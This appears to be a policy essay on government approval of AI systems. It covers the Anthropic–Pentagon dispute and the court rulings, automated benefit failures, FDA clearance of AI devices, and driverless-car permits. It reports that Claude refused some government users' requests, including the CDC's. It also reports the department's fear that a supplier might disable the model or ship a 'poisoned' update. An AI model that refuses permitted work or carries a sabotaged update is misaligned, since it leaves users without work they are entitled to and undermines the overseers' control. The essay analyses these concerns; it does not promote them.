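American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the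 fullest public account of what followed, most of it undisputed.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

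Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the government needs it.

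Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left" and "woke". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others began cutting off access to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

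Anthropic received its formal designation as a "supply chain risk" on 4 March. Congress had created the label so that officials could exclude suppliers who might sabotage military computer systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Two days later, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

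### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Congress requires anyone challenging a decision under the second to go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to that court. The company therefore sued in both California and Washington. A judge in California struck down the Pentagon's designation under the first law, and a month later, in September, the appeals court upheld the exclusion under the second.

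In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the facts did not support the label. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. By the end of the case, the government's lawyers no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. They accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their case depended on whether the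 government could trust Anthropic.

Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the department from the beginning. In April they refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the current model mattered little because the Pentagon would need a totally different one in three months. But Judge Karen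 Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one on 25 September, with Katsas writing for the majority and Henderson dissenting. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a recent dispute about an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

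The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one Katsas applied covers manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to use against an American supplier with no hostile purpose. The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin described a case in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The government's evidence about the overseas operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a contractor, had questioned Claude's use. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

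Lin's account is much more convincing on sabotage, because officials would hardly have been close to signing a new contract with a company they feared would sabotage them. Katsas is right that the military needs to know whether a model will refuse an order. That is a good reason to buy a different model, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' military systems. It does not justify barring defence contractors from using Claude for payroll, as Hegseth's original announcement did.

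On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records show which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

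For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to many civilian agencies and its other business with defence contractors, unless a higher court overturns it. The government had already appealed against her March order.

### Who should set the limits on military use?

The Pentagon has a good argument from democracy. Americans elect a president to command their armed forces and a Congress to make the laws that bind them, but they do not elect Anthropic's leaders. A modern army depends on private companies for satellites, cloud computing and communications. If each could decide which lawful operations to support, the military would need the consent of several of them to fight a war. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called during an operation,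 which would be a bad arrangement if a missile were already in flight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier that the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

People who wanted Anthropic to hold firm might object to how other companies used the same power. For example, a supplier with large sales in China could refuse to help defend Taiwan.

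Anthropic's best argument is that it trained Claude and has seen how it fails. An engine maker can warn an air force not to fly above a certain altitude without taking over its command. Anthropic also did not ask for a general right to approve individual missions, and it had allowed almost everything else the Pentagon wanted, including hacking.

Its second argument concerns the word "lawful". The executive's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret. The law also has gaps. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy data people have shared with private companies, such as their internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. A few analysts could never have read all of it, but an AI model could, and it might infer the most private details of each person's life. Such surveillance might be legal and still be something most Americans would forbid if Congress asked them.

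According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon in the short run, though the Pentagon had reason to dislike the precedent.

The government should decide how the military fights, but a company should be free to refuse to sell it a tool for a particular purpose. If a company refuses, the government should buy elsewhere. Both sides came close to this position. Amodei offered to help the government switch suppliers, and Hegseth said he had others. The dispute became dangerous when officials went beyond cancelling the contract and tried to cut the company off from unrelated customers.

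Contracts are also a poor way to protect the public from surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials and companies negotiate them in private, and a less scrupulous supplier can accept terms that another has refused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei privately called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Limits on military AI that survive a change of supplier will have to come from Congress.

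The dispute matters for pre-deployment approval because officials used a power meant for something else to win an argument. Under an approval law, they could also have threatened to reject Anthropic's next model. Lin could identify retaliation partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced their motives on social media. An official who let a review run for four months would leave much less evidence.

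### Three failures in benefit administration

Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all used automated systems to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Each system harmed at least tens of thousands of people, and officials defended it for years.

Australia's scheme, now known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The government took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. A student might earn A$26,000 by working for half the year and claim benefits while out of work for the other half. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and assume that the student had earned and hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits. Before Robodebt, staff would usually have asked the employer, but under the scheme the student had to find old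 payslips or accept a debt.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would probably be unlawful unless the legislation changed. In 2017 members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because the method did not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts, and went on using the method on other people. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero and argued that nothing was left to decide. The government conceded in November 2019, in a second test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid for Deanna Amato. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in 2025 agreed to another A$475 million.

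A harsh rule did more to cause the Dutch scandal than a computer did. The tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare. If a parent could not document a small part of the costs, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid her share of €200 might owe all €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a model, trained on earlier cases, to choose which applications its staff should examine. For some of that time the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examining an application often could not see why the model had given it a high score.

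The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court continued to uphold the repayment rule until October 2019. By then a lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament had uncovered much of what had happened. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government, which had already begun offering victims at least €30,000 each, resigned the following month.

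In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its unemployment insurance. The software compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, a mistake much like Australia's. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding a new job. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could declare the claim fraudulent with no agency employee involved. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 owed $15,000 plus interest.

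Unions and legal advocates sued in 2015, and the state stopped making fully automated fraud decisions that year. After a federal settlement in 2017, the state reviewed the old cases and paid back about $21 million. Michigan argued that victims could not sue it for further damages, and its supreme court did not reject this argument until 2022. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended.

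| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or cases | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 63,000 fraud decisions |
| Errors or sums | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, of which people paid about A$750 million | Debts often in the tens of thousands of euros | 85% of decisions wrong without staff, 44% with some staff involvement |
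| Time until officials changed course | About four years | Six years or more | About two years |
| Who forced the change | Claimants, legal aid lawyers and a federal court | Journalists, a lawyer, members of parliament and the ombudsman | Unions, legal advocates and courts |

All three systems used simple rules or basic models, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a modern language model would be wrong. A modern model could read a payslip and might have noticed that the student worked for only half the year. These cases are better evidence about institutions. If staff had checked 500 of MiDAS's automatic fraud decisions by hand before sending them, they would have found about 425 mistakes. But no one at the agency had both a reason to run this test and the power to stop the launch.

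Officials had financial reasons not to look for errors. Recovered debts counted as savings in Australia's budget. In Michigan, the account that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. Appeals also made the error rate seem lower than it was. Suppose an office sends 100,000 debt notices, half of them wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly accused people appeals and wins. The office sees 5,000 errors and believes its error rate is 5%, when it is 50%. By contrast, a shop that overcharged half its customers would lose many of them even if few complained.

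Democratic accountability did work in the end, through courts, an ombudsman and a parliament, all of which are parts of the state. No company's internal structure has ever forced it to investigate itself as publicly as Australia did. But these institutions acted after the damage was done, and an approval process is meant to prevent it.

Facial recognition, which is closer to today's AI, shows a similar pattern. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft and held him for about 30 hours after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Again, a victim with outside lawyers secured a rule that officials could have adopted before they bought the software.

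### Who approves the approver?

American agencies mostly approve their own AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in conditions like those in which it will be used and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review the assessment. The agency also has to monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and give anyone the system harms a way to appeal to a human. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using systems that fell short.

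These rules resemble pre-deployment approval, except that the applicant and the approver work for the same person. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement for a particular system if meeting it would make people less safe overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. The White House has disclosed less about its review of private frontier models. But a chief AI officer answers to the agency's leaders, who may have promised Congress the savings expected from the system, and OMB, which receives the waiver reports, is also responsible for holding down spending. The rules also let small pilots go ahead without meeting all the requirements, even though Robodebt began as a pilot.

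The rules would probably not have covered Robodebt or most of MiDAS anyway. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a yearly salary by 26, and the EU's definition does much the same. A law that sorts systems by technical sophistication can therefore miss some of the most harmful ones. It would make more sense to sort them by what they can do to people. OMB's memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so states such as Michigan have to write their own rules.

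The largest exemption is for national security. M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of national security systems, which include computers used for intelligence, for military command and in weapons. The Pentagon's own directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department's evaluation of each new version of Claude shows that it can test models properly, but Congress and the public have to rely on the department's own account of most of the results.

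European law has a similar gap. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act does apply if police later use the same system in an ordinary investigation, but it gives them more freedom than a company would have. In an urgent case, they may start using a high-risk system before they have authorisation, as long as they apply without undue delay and discard the results if the authority refuses. They also register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

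Governments could let judges, inspectors and legislators with security clearance examine the AI they deploy, as they already do with secret surveillance programmes. Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew how a targeting system fails would exploit it, and the EU's members never gave it responsibility for their national security. These are reasons to restrict who sees the test results, but they do not explain why the people who use an AI system should be the only ones who check it.

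### Limits on states and on companies

Amodei wants the law to restrict governments' use of AI as well as companies'. He accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but wants to ban them inside the United States, including for police. He wants weapons used abroad to be subject to courts, legislation and senior commanders. This could mean giving a judge or legal panel an off switch, or training the systems to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. He argues that a drone army might obey illegal orders that human soldiers would sometimes refuse.

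An off switch would be hard to build. A judge who learns about an unlawful attack an hour later can stop only the next one, and an enemy would try very hard to get hold of the switch. Training a weapon to recognise legitimate authority would mean trusting the methods that Anthropic considered too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on domestic use is simpler and would be easier to enforce, because police have no plausible need for such weapons.

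His other proposals are more practical. Congress could close the gap that lets agencies buy personal data in bulk, which would settle half of the Pentagon dispute without requiring any company to police its customer. Amodei also wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government is using against them. Such access might have helped in Australia, where many people paid because they did not know the method was unlawful and could not afford a lawyer. But this proposal is hard to reconcile with the government's early access to models under Executive Order 14409, and someone would have to pay for it. Amodei would also benefit commercially because Anthropic sells AI, though that does not make the principle wrong.

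He adds that powerful AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Private firms run most American power grids, hospitals and insurers, and their customers often have almost as little choice as benefit claimants. A household cannot choose another electricity network, and a patient cannot switch insurers in the middle of treatment. Trade secrecy can also hide a company's mistakes as effectively as classification hides a government's.

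In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and other researchers reported racial bias in commercial software that American hospitals and insurers were using to decide which patients should get extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave them lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospitals had a choice of suppliers and could be sued, but neither competition nor liability exposed the bias. It was found by researchers with access to the records, and the manufacturer then worked with them to reduce it.

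Approving the underlying model would not have prevented any of these failures, because the harm came from how an organisation used the model. A benefit office or an insurer could use a frontier model to reject valid claims even if the model had passed every test for cyberattack and biological weapons. Any ministry or company that deploys AI in a critical system should have to test it on realistic cases and let an outsider check the results. The EU AI Act goes part of the way. Once its high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, public bodies will have to assess how certain systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and so will private firms that provide public services, score people's credit or price life and health insurance.

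## What approval has done for AI medical devices and driverless cars

Governments have years of experience approving two kinds of AI product, medical devices and driverless cars. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995, and California has issued permits for cars without a human driver since 2018. Both programmes have produced a useful record of failures, but it is much harder to tell how many failures they prevented.

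### Three routes to market for medical AI

Software counts as a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes three ways to get such a product to market. The maker can apply for 510(k) clearance if the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the FDA can classify the product as a new type of device through the De Novo route. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires strong clinical evidence.

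Almost all AI devices take the first route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices then on the FDA's list (96%) had 510(k) clearance. This route often requires no clinical trial, because the maker only has to show that the new device is about as safe and effective as an older one. For example, the maker of a program that marks possible tumours might show that it finds about as many as an older program in a set of stored scans, but would not have to show that doctors who use the program make better decisions. Each new device can also become the standard of comparison for the next, so small differences can add up over several generations.

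Clearing simple software through the light route costs a few hundred thousand dollars, while a complex high-risk device that needs trials costs tens of millions, according to the Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*. The institute opposes most of this regulation and argues that even the lower cost drives companies towards products that need no review. That may be true of some companies, but the FDA has still authorised many AI devices. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list grew from 950 devices in August 2024 to 1,614 in the update of 4 September 2026, and the FDA does not consider the list comprehensive.

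Most of these devices do one narrow job. As of July 2025, 77% were for radiology, where software can look for a particular sign of disease in one kind of image. None of the devices authorised by September 2026 used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked all 950 devices then on the list against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions caused 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

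Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Including recent devices exaggerates this pattern, because one cleared in 2024 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But a survival analysis by Lee and colleagues, which allows for this, still found that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year. The figures for later years work out at roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Many of the faults therefore appeared soon after doctors began using the devices, which suggests that more testing beforehand could have caught some of them.

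Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. This doesn't prove that validation prevents faults, since careful companies may both test more and build better products. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they may have missed some tests. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, giving users more chances to find a fault.

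Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A recall can be a software correction rather than a product's removal, and an unrecalled device may still be useless. The study also has no comparison group of similar AI devices sold without clearance, so it can't measure how much the FDA's review helped. It does show that 510(k) clearance is weak evidence that an AI device works in a clinic.

### Updates and exemptions

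Makers of AI devices want to retrain them on new data, and a full review of each update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Sandalow and colleagues explain that the plan must describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking approval again.

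For example, the maker of a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms in adults might plan to retrain it twice a year and release each version only if it does at least as well on a fixed test. The maker could not use the plan to start selling the program for children, because a change must stay within the uses the FDA has approved. The system works for improvements the maker can foresee, but it would be harder to use for a general-purpose model whose new version may have abilities its developer did not expect.

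Some medical software doesn't need the FDA's permission. In 2016 Congress exempted general wellness software and some programs that support clinical decisions, as long as the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products that legally count as devices. By 2026, according to the Cato Institute, it had extended this policy to more decision-support software and to some sensors that measure blood pressure or blood oxygen for wellness purposes. The FDA also doesn't review symptom checkers, which ask about a person's complaints and list possible illnesses.

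General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the system because their makers do not sell them for medical use, though millions of Americans ask them about their health. The Cato Institute says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records, to fit the wellness exemption. The FDA may therefore review a program that measures one kind of tumour but not a chatbot that answers questions about any kind.

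The Cato Institute would exempt chatbots from premarket review if their developers reported harm and disclosed how well the chatbots perform. FDA staff proposed more oversight in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), which calls for special ways to evaluate language models and for repeated monitoring where hospitals use AI. An FDA advisory committee considered testing a model somewhat like a doctor, with standard exam material followed by supervised practice. Members recognised that the analogy is weak because AI systems do not reason as people do. A medical exam is useful partly because someone who passes it can usually do many related things that it does not cover, which may not be true of an AI system.

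### Permits for driverless cars

American car makers do not need federal approval before selling a new model. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then investigate defects and order recalls. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

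States regulate driverless cars differently. California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a human driver, to test without one, and to deploy the cars commercially. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's plan to protect passengers in a larger area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Arizona, Texas and Georgia had no comparable system of driving permits when Waymo started there, although Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires authorisation.

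California's permits are hard to get, but the state has relied heavily on companies' own assurances in granting them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only six that have received one to test without a driver and three that have received one to deploy. Under the 2018 rules, a company that wanted to deploy had to certify that its cars could obey all the rules of the road. New rules in April 2026 also require at least 50,000 test miles with a human driver before an ordinary car can go driverless.

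Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a closed track. It showed only six of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, which would mean about 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. Average drivers in Waymo's cities are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous as those drivers would still have about a 39% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. Test drivers also prevent crashes by taking over in time, although a company can learn a lot from how often they have to. The skills test that Liu and colleagues propose would give officials better evidence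 than mileage alone.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

In August 2023 California let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco to 24 hours a day. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It thought either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to cut its fleet by half.

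On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise met state officials the next day, but they left unaware of the dragging and learned of it from another agency. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to show it all despite a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

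The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and never got the permits back. In November 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors then stopped funding the robotaxi business.

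California's permit system had let a flawed car onto the road, but it also allowed the state to remove it quickly. The fine was trivial for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, while losing its permits ended its business in its most important city. The threat of losing permits gives other companies a strong reason to be honest with the DMV. But it did not make Cruise honest, and officials depended on the company for the evidence, much as the FAA had depended on Boeing.

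### Waymo's freeway ban

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV milder powers. It can now reduce a company's fleet, shorten its operating hours, bar it from certain kinds of road or require a human in the car. Seven months later, the DMV used one of these restrictions against Waymo, which had begun carrying public passengers on freeways in November 2025.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state once in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026), but the corrective measures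 had not solved the problem.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the faults. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the incidents on Route 101, and it kept operating on city streets. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. The DMV did not announce its decision until 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

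This looks like a sensible use of the power. Officials acted before a construction worker was hurt, withdrew permission only for the dangerous kind of driving, and said what it would take to get it back. With Cruise in 2023, their only options were a voluntary deal or a complete shutdown. But the DMV had allowed freeway driving in the first place, and only a second set of incidents showed that the repairs after May were inadequate.

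### Do permits make the cars safer?

Waymo has published the largest analysis of driverless car safety, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common.

Waymo counted its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human rate it used police records and traffic figures from the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It excluded human driving on freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence either way on whether California was right to ban Waymo from freeways. It also raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. By my rough calculation, the reduction would still be about 74% without that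 adjustment.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded minor bumps that a human driver would not have reported, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

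Injuries fell partly because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle, which accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. But Waymo's analysis also found an 82% drop in crashes where an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on the number of passengers. The cars do seem much safer than the average driver on city streets.

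It is far less clear that permits are the reason. If they made a large difference, we might expect Waymo to outperform human drivers by more in California than elsewhere.

| City | Comparable state permit in 2021–24 | All police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | Yes | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
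| Phoenix | No | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | No | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | No | Not studied | 87% fewer |

The figures show no consistent pattern. Weighting Waymo's numbers by mileage gives 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the two Californian areas and 77% fewer in the other three. But Waymo's cars were in more injury crashes per million miles in California (0.76) than elsewhere (0.57). The reduction was larger in California only because human drivers had a much higher injury crash rate there.

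Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because Waymo develops its driving system for the whole country. If California's rules made the company more careful, passengers in Phoenix would benefit too. After California acted against Cruise and Waymo, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides in those states. Comparing companies might be more informative, but IIHS points out that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

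Permits did not stop Waymo from building a safe service, and the power to withdraw them let California deal quickly with two dangerous situations. Waymo also built a good safety record in states without such permits, which suggests that much of its safety comes from its own standards, federal crash reports and the fear of lawsuits.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Regulators approve medical devices and driverless cars for defined uses. The FDA clears a program for particular patients and conditions, and the DMV allows a car on particular roads. Officials could do the same for specific applications of a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a hospital uses to advise patients with diabetes, but they could not list everything that people might do with the underlying model. The FDA's experience also shows that it is risky to rely on a developer's stated purpose for a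 product, since a company can avoid review by changing how it describes the product.

Cars are also unusually easy to judge by results. Crashes are clearly bad, human drivers provide a standard of comparison, and Waymo's fleet drives enough miles to make its crash rates statistically meaningful. AI catastrophes have no comparable measure. In the earlier example, society benefited from releasing a model only if the chance of disaster was below 0.6%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, officials would need to see about 500 similar releases without a disaster.

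For smaller harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, regulators could learn more from driverless cars. Developers could report incidents and how much people used their models, so that outsiders could calculate incident rates. The reports should contain specific facts as well as the company's account. Jang had a language model read operators' descriptions of crashes. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which contact data showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The descriptions apparently made the cars look more passive than they were. Even good reporting rules would miss incidents that developers don't notice, and misuse of a chatbot is harder to notice than damage to a car.

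Withdrawal works well for a robotaxi fleet because the company controls every car. A developer has similar control over a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Medical devices are in between, because hospitals and patients already have them. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

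California's rule on testing may be the most useful to copy. A company needs a permit before it tests a self-driving car on public roads, even with a trained driver and no customers, because a test car can kill someone. AI developers have usually treated testing as a private matter because they assumed that a model under test can't reach the public. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this assumption can be wrong.

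## Ways to limit the power to approve

California handled Waymo better than Cruise partly because new rules had given officials options between a request and a complete shutdown. Congress could design a power over AI models with similar care. The bluntest version would make every frontier release wait for an agency's permission. The agency would rely largely on the developer's own evidence, and it could refuse for any reason and take as long as it liked. The designs below narrow that power, move part of it elsewhere or improve the evidence behind it. Most of them reduce one problem but make another slightly worse.

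### A short list of dangers

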